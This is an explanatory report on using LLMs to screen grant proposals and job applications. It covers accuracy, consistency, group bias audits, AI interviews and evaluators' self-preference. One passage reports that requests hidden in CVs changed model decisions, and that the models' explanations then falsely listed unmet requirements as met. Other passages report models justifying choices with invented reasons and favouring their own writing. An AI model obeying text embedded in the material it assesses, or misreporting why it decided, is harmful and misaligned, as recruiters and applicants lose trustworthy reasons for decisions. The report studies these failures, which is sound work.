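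Giving a model the full application does not clearly make its scores more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) gave a similar set of models 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from Gemma when it was given only titles and summaries. With the full text, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24, though the sample is small enough for that drop to be chance. But a model that scores applications as well without the applicant's plan can't be assessing the plan, and Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses".

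In 26 cases, two expert panels had scored the same Swedish application, and their scores correlated at 0.62, nearly twice the best LLM result. The LLMs' scores agreed more with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores. The LLMs seem to apply similar criteria that only partly match the experts', so agreement from a second LLM is weaker support for a ranking than agreement from a second expert.

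Wennerås and Wold used these Swedish files in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. An LLM that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced that disparity.

### What a correlation of 0.26 would cost

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and lets an LLM reject the 200 with the lowest scores. How many of the best 100 does it lose? Let $Q$ be a proposal's quality by whatever standard the funder accepts, and $S$ the LLM's score. Assume that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

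$$S = \rho Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, also normal, that has nothing to do with quality. With $\rho = 0.26$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The lowest 20% of scores are those below -0.84.
2. The best tenth of proposals have a quality above 1.28, and their average quality is about 1.75.
3. A proposal with a quality of 1.75 gets a score of 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46 on average, and its possible scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²) = 0.97.
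4. To be among the lowest 20%, its score has to fall (0.84 + 0.46) / 0.97 = 1.34 standard deviations short of that average. The chance of this is about 9%.

Using the whole range of the best tenth, instead of its average, gives almost the same answer, so the funder loses about nine of its best 100 proposals. With a correlation of 0.6, roughly that between the two Swedish panels, step 3 gives an average score of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The score then has to fall 2.37 standard deviations short, and the funder loses about one. Rejecting 200 proposals at random would lose 20. (The formula uses an ordinary correlation and not a rank correlation, but the difference here is tiny.)

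The loss depends at least as much on how many applications the organisation rejects. This table gives the share of the best tenth that it loses:

| Applications rejected | At random | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Lowest 80% | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| Lowest 90% | 90% | 80% | 61% |

A funder can use a poor score to remove the weakest fifth of applications and lose fairly few good ones. If it used the same score to pick 100 winners, it would miss about 80 of the best 100, only slightly better than a lottery. Employers' decisions mostly fall in the lower rows of the table. A hospital that advances 100 of 500 applicants using a score that correlates at 0.26 would lose about 33 of its best 50. To keep 40 of them, it would need a score that correlates at about 0.8. The "la Caixa" Foundation's success in flagging applications that are likely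 to lose is therefore weak evidence that software can find an employer the best eight people in 140.

Sandström and Thelwall also suggest using an LLM to break ties between proposals that experts rate equally. It would be quicker than a committee, and perhaps no less fair. But Gemma's 57–61% accuracy was measured on all kinds of pairs, including ones that were far apart. On near-ties, its accuracy would probably be closer to 50%.

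### Why reviewers are an imperfect standard

The 9% figure is calculated as if the reviewers' average were correct. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlate at only 0.24, so even the average of three or four scores depends a good deal on chance, and some of the LLM's apparent error is noise in that average.

A simple model gives a rough estimate by treating each reviewer's score as a view that all competent reviewers share, plus the reviewer's own noise. One reviewer's score then correlates with the shared view at √0.24, or 0.49. Gemma correlates with single reviewers at 0.19, so its correlation with the shared view is 0.19 / 0.49, just under 0.4. The model also predicts that Gemma should correlate with the average of three reviewers at about 0.27, close to the 0.26 that Thelwall and colleagues found. Under this model, if the funder rejects the lowest 20%, Gemma wrongly rejects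 about 5% of the best tenth, and a single human reviewer about 3%. This comparison is more favourable to the LLM than setting its earlier 9% loss against perfect sorting, and it is fairer for a funder whose alternative is a single human reviewer.

But the view reviewers share can be wrong. Reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals in their own speciality, and in a field with rival schools the score may depend on the reviewer's school. The Swedish reviewers presumably shared a lower opinion of women than of men. An LLM that has picked up the same prejudice from its training data will agree with reviewers more often without its scores being any more valid.

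The normal model also assumes that errors are random, but an LLM's errors may well be systematic. Thelwall and colleagues expect human experts to be more open than LLMs to an emerging problem, such as a new virus. If most of the nine proposals a funder loses each year are on unfamiliar topics, it loses more research than it would if the nine were random, and a correlation coefficient won't show the difference.

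### Proposals with deliberate faults

One way to test an LLM without relying on reviewers' opinions is to add faults to a real proposal and see whether the LLM finds them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) did this with six computer science proposals and 42 kinds of fault, including inflated budgets, missing key staff, shortened timetables and unexplained acronyms. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed each version. Three other LLMs judged whether the review had criticised the fault, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 of these judgements against a person's.

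The reviews caught 21.2% of the faults. They were best at spotting a mismatch between the proposal and the funding call (an average detection score of 0.41 out of 1) and worst at spotting unclear writing (0.06). No review pointed out an unexplained acronym. Thorne and colleagues think this is because LLMs are good at working out what an unclear passage means, so they fill the gap instead of flagging it. When the model read the whole proposal in one go, it fully caught only 28 of 393 cases of a weakened team.

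Having the model review the proposal section by section, instead of all at once, raised the detection score from 0.17 to 0.29. It also made the scores more repeatable. About half of their variation came from real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the whole-document method. The rest was mostly noise between runs, so a funder that used the whole-document method twice could get two quite different rankings. A system in which five AI "personas" reviewed the proposal and a sixth combined their views cost much more and did no better than a single reading.

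A low detection rate leads to false advances more directly than to false rejections, because a fault that the LLM misses cannot lower the score. But the study did not give human reviewers the damaged versions, so it does not show how the LLM's 21.2% detection rate compares with theirs. A busy expert with a 30-page proposal would also miss some of the faults. All six proposals came from one university department, and a larger model might catch more faults.

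### CVs with known differences

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, apply a similar idea to hiring. They took 186 job advertisements and had LLMs write a CV for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing required ones. They paired the CVs so that one candidate had every qualification the other had and at least one more, which means a competent screener should always choose that candidate. They did not use past hires or human ratings as the standard because recruiters make mistakes and can be biased.

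When the two CVs differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 99% of the time and GPT-5 98–99%, depending on which LLM had written the CVs. When they differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87–93% of the time, GPT-5 83–90%, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, 50–59%. Larger and newer models generally did better, so an employer can't infer much about the product it uses from a different LLM's good test results.

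The models could call a tie, and for the median model, 93% of the errors were ties where one candidate was clearly better. Castleman and colleagues prefer this kind of error to a wrong choice because a person can review the ties. This only helps if someone does review them, and an employer that needs 30 names from 140 and has no time to read the applications has to break the ties in some other way.

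The researchers also tested pairs of candidates with equal qualifications but different signs of race or gender, for which the right answer was a tie. Most models chose one candidate or the other more than 10% of the time. In some explanations, the models rated the two as equally qualified but chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was much the same.

These results somewhat overstate how well the models would do in practice. On real CVs from a Reddit forum, altered in the same way, the share of correct choices fell from 97% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5. Real shortlisting is also rarely as simple as the test. The hospital has to compare someone with five years' experience and no SQL with someone who has excellent SQL and two years' experience. The test has no right answer for that pair, so although a model that fails it should not be used for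 screening, one that passes may still be a poor judge of most of the comparisons that matter.

### The same candidate, presented differently

A screener should also give the same answer when only the presentation of a CV changes. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five ways: as bullet points, as paragraphs, with padding, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of garbled layout produced by extracting text from a PDF. An automatic check removed any version that changed the facts. Each LLM then scored every CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores.

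The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, put the stronger candidate first in 78% of pairs. But the outcome changed in 29.6% of pairs when both candidates' CVs changed from bullet points to another format, such as paragraphs. For the other LLMs in the main comparison, the figure was between 28.5% and 45.6%.

A changed outcome may correct an earlier mistake rather than introduce one. In one pair in five, the two candidates were equally competent, so a tiny change in either score could alter the result. The models were all small, and the best of them was among the weakest in the tests by Castleman and colleagues, so a leading commercial model would probably be more consistent. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. Simple keyword matching changed only about 4% of its outcomes, partly because the rewritten CVs kept many of the key phrases, but it put the stronger candidate first less than half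 the time.

### Scores, verdicts and head-to-head comparisons

Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India by adding and removing qualifications, then asked four open-weight LLMs to assess them in several ways.

Scores out of 100 reflected differences in qualifications best, while pass/fail verdicts hid many of them. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. However, each model uses the scale differently. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own pass/fail verdicts was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that switches to a new model and keeps the old cut-off may therefore reject far more or far fewer people.

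**Head-to-head comparisons** depended heavily on the order of the CVs. All four models favoured the second CV they read. Two did so so strongly that they chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. When the models ranked four CVs, the strongest did best when it came last. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and count disagreements as ties, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

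**Checklists** gave the most uneven result. The models had to classify each qualification as shown in the CV, not shown or unclear. All four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added, but the detection rate for missing required qualifications ranged from 87% for the best model to 26% for the worst. This is worrying because a checklist looks like the most transparent method, and a recruiter who sees SQL wrongly marked as present has little reason to check the CV.

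Roy and colleagues advise employers to run a small pilot on their own jobs before relying on any of these methods. Their audit uses synthetic CVs and has no data on how the candidates would have performed at work, so it tests only how the methods apply stated criteria.

Roy and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with the reasons given for them. They took cases that a model had already decided and added a request for the opposite decision, either from a member of staff or in the CV itself. The request changed the decision in 93 of 2,191 cases. In all 93, the model's explanation had a new fault, such as listing an unmet requirement as met. Only eight new faults appeared in the other 2,098 cases. Roy and colleagues conclude that LLMs' decisions and justifications often diverge. However, the figures count faults that the request introduced, so they support this conclusion only for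 decisions that somebody has manipulated and are little evidence of how often explanations go wrong in normal use.

It is still a serious weakness. If a model shortlists an unqualified person because of a hidden request and then produces an explanation that lists every requirement as met, a recruiter who checks the decision by reading that explanation will approve it.

### What AI interviews add

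In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report a much larger test with real jobs and real outcomes. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters, who also had each applicant's standardised test result, then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. According to Zhao and Wei, the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the firm assigned directly to a human or the AI.

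Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 would get one after an AI interview. The people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than humans, or no better.

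Perhaps the recruiters were simply more generous towards applicants they had not met. In that case, the extra people hired should have been weaker, and more of them should have left early or worked less well. That did not happen. Starts and 30-day stays rose by about the same proportion, so those who started were about as likely to stay as before. (Chicago Booth also reports that they were 6% more likely to stay, which does not fit the other two figures if all three cover the same people.)

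Better information is therefore the likelier explanation, and the transcripts support this. The AI's interviews were more consistent than human recruiters' interviews but still adapted to the applicant, and they brought out more information relevant to hiring. When recruiters each interview in their own way, one may ask about shift work while another forgets, and the decision-maker has to compare answers to different questions. Faster scheduling may also explain some of the rise in job starts. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that applicants could book an interview with the AI sooner, and a faster process gives people less time to take another job.

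The same article reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. The longer reviews used up some of the time recruiters saved by not conducting the interviews themselves.

The experiment does not show whether AI can judge applicants. People made the hiring decisions in every group, so it provides no comparison between human and AI judgement of the same interview. It also covers only customer service jobs, where employers hire many people for similar work. A job that takes a year to learn may need more than 30 days of data. The experiment did not test the first sift either, because applicants entered it only after passing an initial screening, according to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025). The results therefore do not support rejecting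 90% of applicants on their CVs alone.

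## Unequal treatment of groups of applicants

A screening system can make mistakes more often with some groups than with others, and an overall accuracy figure won't show this. If equal numbers of qualified men and women apply for a job, software that screens out 5% of them might be screening out 2% of the men and 8% of the women.

### Three things people call bias

**Scoring identical applications differently.** Suppose an LLM gives the pharmacy analyst a 4 when her CV has a typically white name and a 3 when it has a typically Black one. A funder's LLM makes the same mistake if it gives the same proposal a lower score when the lead researcher is named Petra instead of Peter. Merit cannot explain either difference, because only the name has changed.

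**Proxies for group membership.** Statisticians call a feature that stands in for group membership a proxy. Even if the hospital deleted every name, a model trained on its past decisions might mark down applicants with career gaps. If more women than men take time off to care for relatives, the model would then mark down more women. In funding, a model may learn to prefer the phrasing of native English speakers without receiving anyone's nationality.

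A neutral criterion can select groups at different rates. An employer that rejects everyone with a criminal record, for example, may exclude more people from some racial groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) warned employers against such blanket exclusions in 2012 and withdrew the guidance in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026). A fellowship that counts publications over the past five years will tend to select fewer people who spent one of those years on parental leave. The organisation may still have a good reason for its criterion. A hospital that needs someone who can use SQL has to ask for that skill, even if more men than women have it.

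Whether a feature is a proxy or a fair criterion depends on what it predicts. A two-year career gap is a fair criterion if database skills fade in two years, and a proxy if they don't. An organisation that has never tested whether its screening is valid can't tell which it is using.

### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a hospital advances 48 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 24% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 15 / 24 = 0.625.

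American federal agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The hospital would have to advance 39 women instead of 30 to pass. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October the EEOC submitted for White House review a rule that would probably withdraw this guideline. The rule would not change the underlying statute, and auditors of AI tools still use the threshold.

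The four-fifths guideline works poorly with very small or very large numbers of applicants. If an employer advances four of 20 men and three of 20 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which fails, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1. A retailer that advances 20% of 50,000 men and 17% of 50,000 women has a ratio of 0.85 and passes, although 1,500 fewer women got through and chance cannot explain the difference. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* reports that in 2023 the EEOC cautioned employers that meeting the guideline might not be enough to make an AI tool lawful. The EEOC suggested asking vendors whether they had used a test of statistical significance instead of the guideline.

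An employer can also pass at every stage and fail overall. Here, half of the men and 45% of the women pass each of three stages:

| | Men | Women | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8,000 | 8,000 | | |
| Passed screening | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reached the shortlist | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Got an offer | 1,000 | 729 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The ratios multiply, so three stages at 0.9 each give an overall ratio of about 0.73. A vendor that audits only its own screening tool will report 0.9, and only the employer has the figures for the whole process.

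### How a paired audit works

The ratio shows that outcomes differ but not why. As National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains, adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, separate from any legal theory about the cause. To find out whether a screener reacts to group membership itself, researchers use a paired audit. They create two applications that match in everything that matters for the job, give one a typically white name and the other a typically Black one, submit both, and repeat this thousands of times. Pairs in which both candidates succeed or both fail do not affect the gap, which is

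$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate succeeds, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named one does, and $n$ the total number of pairs.

The best recent figures for human employers come from Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Men and women did equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

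Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of audit on 14 LLMs. They took 6,007 real entry-level job postings, invented four pairs of candidates for each, and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. After dropping incomplete records, they had each model's answers for 24,024 pairs that differed only by race. For 13 of the models, they also had answers for 48,048 pairs that differed by gender. The table gives some of their results beside those for human employers. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of Black–white pairs in which only one candidate got a "yes".

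| Screener | "Yes" rate | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points | Pairs treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human employers | 24% | 2.1 for white names | None on average | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.1 for white names | 1.9 for men | 6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | No clear gap | 5.8 for women | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 3.0 for Black names | 0.8 for women | 15% |
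| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | No clear gap | 0.7 for women | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 1.6 for Black names | 0.7 for women | 6% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured white candidates or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women.

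GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is about the same size in percentage points as the human gap, for which Kline and colleagues' headline figure is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap is larger, but they put the human gap at 1.6 points. In proportion, the human gap is larger, since employers contacted about 92 Black applicants for every 100 white ones, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 98. GPT-3.5-turbo also advanced 91% of all candidates, so it screened out very few, and its gap might be quite different if it had to pick one in ten. The largest gap in the audit by far is Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women. It advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, the only result below four-fifths.

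A model with no average gap between racial groups can still treat individuals unequally. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates, and in nearly half of those cases it rejected an otherwise identical candidate with a name associated with the other race. These differences favored each race about equally often, so the average gap was close to zero. Some of the differences may be random variation between runs, although the researchers used the setting that should make answers repeatable.

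Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, aimed at making models less prejudiced, first reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero. This explanation would fit OpenAI's models, but the audit did not test it, and the comparison includes only one "before" model.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have reached different results. Gao and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable bias by race or gender in a small number of models. Gao's team objects that the study used real CVs, which also differed in education and experience, and that these differences could have hidden a modest effect of race.

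*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found bias against women and non-white candidates in six open-weight models, three months after Gao and colleagues reported mostly the reverse. The researchers varied the wording of the job advertisement. The models gave women lower scores when the wording was "agentic", meaning that it stressed traits such as ambition and independence. "Communal" wording, which stresses cooperation and care, partly removed the penalty. Wording that hinted at who was welcome lowered the scores of non-white candidates by much more.

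Three differences could explain the contradiction. The first audit gave each model only the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, so the wording of an advertisement could not affect the result. It also signalled race and gender through names, whereas the later study used explicit labels. When the later study's researchers removed those labels, they found that the labels were the main cause of the gaps. Finally, the models differ, and results varied even within one family. Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured Black names, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear racial gap.

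The result of an audit also depends on the task the model is given. A yes/no answer can hide a difference in scores that would decide who makes a shortlist, and asking a model to choose between two candidates can lead it to treat equal candidates as different, as most models did in the CV tests by Castleman and colleagues. An employer therefore learns little about its own system from a published audit of the same model. To test its system, it would have to run the paired applications through its own prompt, with its own job advertisements.

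### Age and disability

Names are weak indicators of age and disability, so tests for bias on these grounds have to vary other details. Kline and colleagues varied the year in which applicants had left high school, and found that a date implying an age over 40 reduced the chance of contact by 0.6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, so their results do not show whether LLMs also disadvantage older applicants. An employer could check for this by changing the dates on a CV, but making a candidate 20 years older usually also adds 20 years of experience, so the two candidates would no longer be equally qualified.

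Unequal treatment of disabled applicants is even harder to detect. Some applicants mention a disability, while others show only a gap from a long illness, which a screener may treat as a weakness. An AI voice interviewer could misunderstand someone with a stammer, and comparing CVs would not reveal this. The adverse impact ratio doesn't help much either, because employers often don't know which applicants are disabled, and a single selection rate for wheelchair users, deaf people and people with depression could hide a serious problem for one of these groups.

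### People, an algorithm, and both together

Auditing a model alone does not show who gets selected when recruiters use it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has given them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can use or skip. The algorithm is a recommender system that matches the text of the advertisement to the text of CVs, rather than an LLM that writes assessments.

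The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each group, Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of available CVs that led to contact from a recruiter, then divided the women's share by the men's.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| The algorithm alone (its top candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

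When recruiters used the list, the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.79, and those they then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together are fairer than either alone, and suggest that seeing the recommendations somehow improves the later search.

The comparison with the algorithm is fairly convincing, since recruiters picked a more balanced group from the algorithm's own list. The combination's advantage over recruiters working alone is doubtful, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked. The algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so fewer women probably matched the skipped jobs. The difference of 0.03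 could account for most of the 0.04 by which the combination beat recruiters alone.

The ratios compare all the men and women in Jobindex's database, not just equally qualified ones, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them even if recruiters chose perfectly. But men also had the higher rate within 74 of the 87 job categories, including childcare, where women's rate was 0.73 of men's. Recruiters could not have been reacting to names or photographs, because Jobindex hides them. The remaining possible explanations are proxies for gender, criteria that favour men, and differences in what the women and men in a category were qualified for. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned some of its preference for men from the years when recruiters could still see candidates' gender.

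An earlier experiment also found that software recommendations do not always make people's choices fairer. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, asked online workers to read eight short biographies, half of them of women, and pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeon. Recommendations from either of two trained models made the workers more accurate, but some recommendations reduced the gender bias in their choices and others increased it. The workers were not recruiters, and they were guessing occupations rather than deciding whom to hire.

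### Grant applicants

The best-known evidence of bias in grant decisions is Wennerås and Wold's finding about how human reviewers treated women who applied for Swedish fellowships. The recent tests of LLMs on Swedish and British proposals mainly measured agreement with experts, and a correlation calculated across all applicants can't show whether a model marks one group down.

**Institution.** The models that scored British proposals did not receive the section about the team, so their results provide little evidence of how a famous university's name would affect an LLM's scores. A funder could test this by swapping the host institution's name in a few hundred old proposals. It would then have to decide what counts as bias, because a proposal can deserve a higher score for its host's equipment but not for its host's prestige.

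**Career stage.** The "la Caixa" Foundation's model does not use the team's research record, so it cannot directly reward applicants for past grants. A funder that assessed researchers more than proposals, as Rees and Wilsdon suggest, would reward them for past grants, even if its software treated every record the same way.

**Language.** Screening by an LLM might help people who write in a second language. The model that Thorne and colleagues tested hardly ever objected to unclear writing, whereas a tired reviewer may give up on an unclear application. A model trained on a funder's past decisions could instead disadvantage these applicants if earlier reviewers preferred fluent English. These tests did not measure the size of either effect.

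**Field.** Software works less well where it has less data. The Swiss National Science Foundation's tool for choosing reviewers, for example, agreed with people much less often in the social sciences and humanities than in the life sciences. If staff did not correct its suggestions, historians would get an unsuitable reviewer more often than biologists would.

### Is a biased algorithm easier to correct?

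Defenders of AI screening often reply, with some force, that people are biased too and that software is easier to fix. Bias is harder to test in a recruiter, who would probably notice the same CV arriving twice under different names. Kline and colleagues sent an average of about 770 applications to each of 108 companies, but could confidently identify only 23 as discriminating against Black applicants. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, could test 14 models on the same candidates under identical conditions. Whoever runs a model can change the prompt, repeat the test the same day and see whether the gap between groups has closed, and the correction then applies to every application.

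Developers can also compare different versions of a model. If two versions predict performance equally well, but one has an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 and the other 0.9, the employer can choose the second, which is fairer. The EEOC wrote in 2023 that developing a tool may produce several comparably effective algorithms, and that an employer could be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory one.

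**Audits of real applicants need data on group membership.** A paired audit avoids this need because the researchers invent the applicants, but it detects only direct reactions to a name or label. To find proxies and unequal criteria, an employer has to know the race, gender or age of its real applicants. Jobindex stopped asking new jobseekers for their gender in 2021 to prevent discrimination, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from the first name for many of the CVs. That works well for gender in Denmark but would work much worse for ethnicity or disability. In the United States, the EEOC is moving to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) describes. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, but a separate proposal would drop the federal duty to keep records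 for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without that data, the argument largely fails except for the kind of bias that a paired audit can find.

**Vendors control access to their products and data.** Gao and colleagues tested the underlying models, not the products that employers buy, which add their own prompts, filters and cut-offs. In the Jobindex study, only the author who works for the company had access to its data. Outsiders can send fictitious applications to employers that use AI, as Kline and colleagues did to large companies, but this tests the software and the recruiters together and is as slow as it was before employers used AI. Applicants who suspect a tool of treating them unfairly may have to sue to learn how it works, as the plaintiffs in the case against the vendor Workday are doing.

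Developers' attempts to remove a bias can also produce the opposite one, which is how Gao and colleagues explain the reversed bias in several models. Adjusting a model by race or gender may also be illegal, because Peng and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law forbids using these features in predictions, even to reduce bias.

Someone also has to want to make the correction. Jobindex had the data that revealed its algorithm's ratio of 0.70, but it did not retrain the algorithm during the 27 months.

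## AI-written applications and shared screening systems

A hospital usually tests its screening software by running a batch of old applications through it and checking its own decisions. Such a test cannot show how applicants change what they write when they expect software to read it, or whether other employers reject the same people.

### Which AI wrote the cover letter

Self-preference is an AI evaluator's tendency to score text higher when the same model wrote it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found this tendency in LLMs that assessed CVs, even after controlling for content quality. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LLMs chose CVs they had written over equivalent human-written ones 67–82% of the time. This made applicants who happened to use the employer's model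 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted.

If nearly everyone uses AI, it matters which AI they use. Pagan and colleagues took ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and matched 50 real CVs to each. Eleven LLMs each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of the models run on companies' servers. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run free on a laptop. The nine hosted models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. Each candidate had eleven different letters, so differences between the candidate's scores with different letters cannot come from their qualifications.

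When the evaluators had only the letter, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points more than the average for the same candidate, and Llama's 0.53 points less. Adding the CV shrank the largest advantage to 0.12 points and changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from second to below average, while the two laptop models stayed at the bottom. Self-preference was more noticeable with the CV included. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average and GPT-5-mini 0.19 above, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

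A fifth of a point matters only to candidates near the cut-off. To see how many would be affected, Pagan and colleagues gave letters by Llama to the 25 candidates whom each evaluator ranked highest on the CV alone, and letters by DeepSeek V3.2 to the other 25. This was the worst pairing of LLMs, and an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. Ordinary noise in the scores did about as much damage, since about two of the 25 lost their places even when everyone used the same LLM.

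Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms people who cannot pay, because they can write only with models that run on a laptop. That seems doubtful, since they are more likely to use the free version of a commercial chatbot than to install an LLM, and two of the three most successful writers, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, are cheap, lightweight models. How disadvantaged poor applicants are depends on what the large companies offer for free, and that can change at any time. Applicants who write their own letters may lose more. The experiment included no human-written letters, but the results of Xu and colleagues suggest this.

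Measurable features of style explain nearly all of the evaluators' preferences. The evaluators rewarded similarity between the letter and the job advertisement by far the most, followed by readability. An applicant can improve both without knowing anything more about the job, and once everyone does so, an employer can learn very little from a high score on the letter.

An employer can test its own system by having several LLMs write letters for the same candidates. The test should include the same documents the employer screens, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine evaluators on letters alone and the least biased when it also had the CV. The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain. The candidates had not applied for these jobs, and even the stronger half averaged only 4.83 out of 10 with a letter attached, so the experiment provides little evidence about excellent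 applicants.

### Grant proposals that resemble earlier awards

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied how American researchers use AI to apply for grants. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals that two large universities had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025, including the unsuccessful ones. They added 131,000 public awards from the same agencies. They estimated AI use from the abstracts:

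1. They measured how often each word occurred in abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT.
2. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the same abstracts and measured the words again.
3. For each later abstract, they estimated what share of its sentences an LLM must have modified to produce its mix of words.

The share rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with around 10–15%.

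To measure originality, Qian and colleagues calculated how far each abstract's content was from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts within each year. Comparing each researcher only with herself, they found that when her AI use rose from low (the 25th percentile) to high (the 75th), her abstract dropped about five places out of 100 among NSF awards and four among NIH awards. The projects themselves seem to have been closer to earlier ones. LLM rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-3.5's rewrites of the 2021 abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals.

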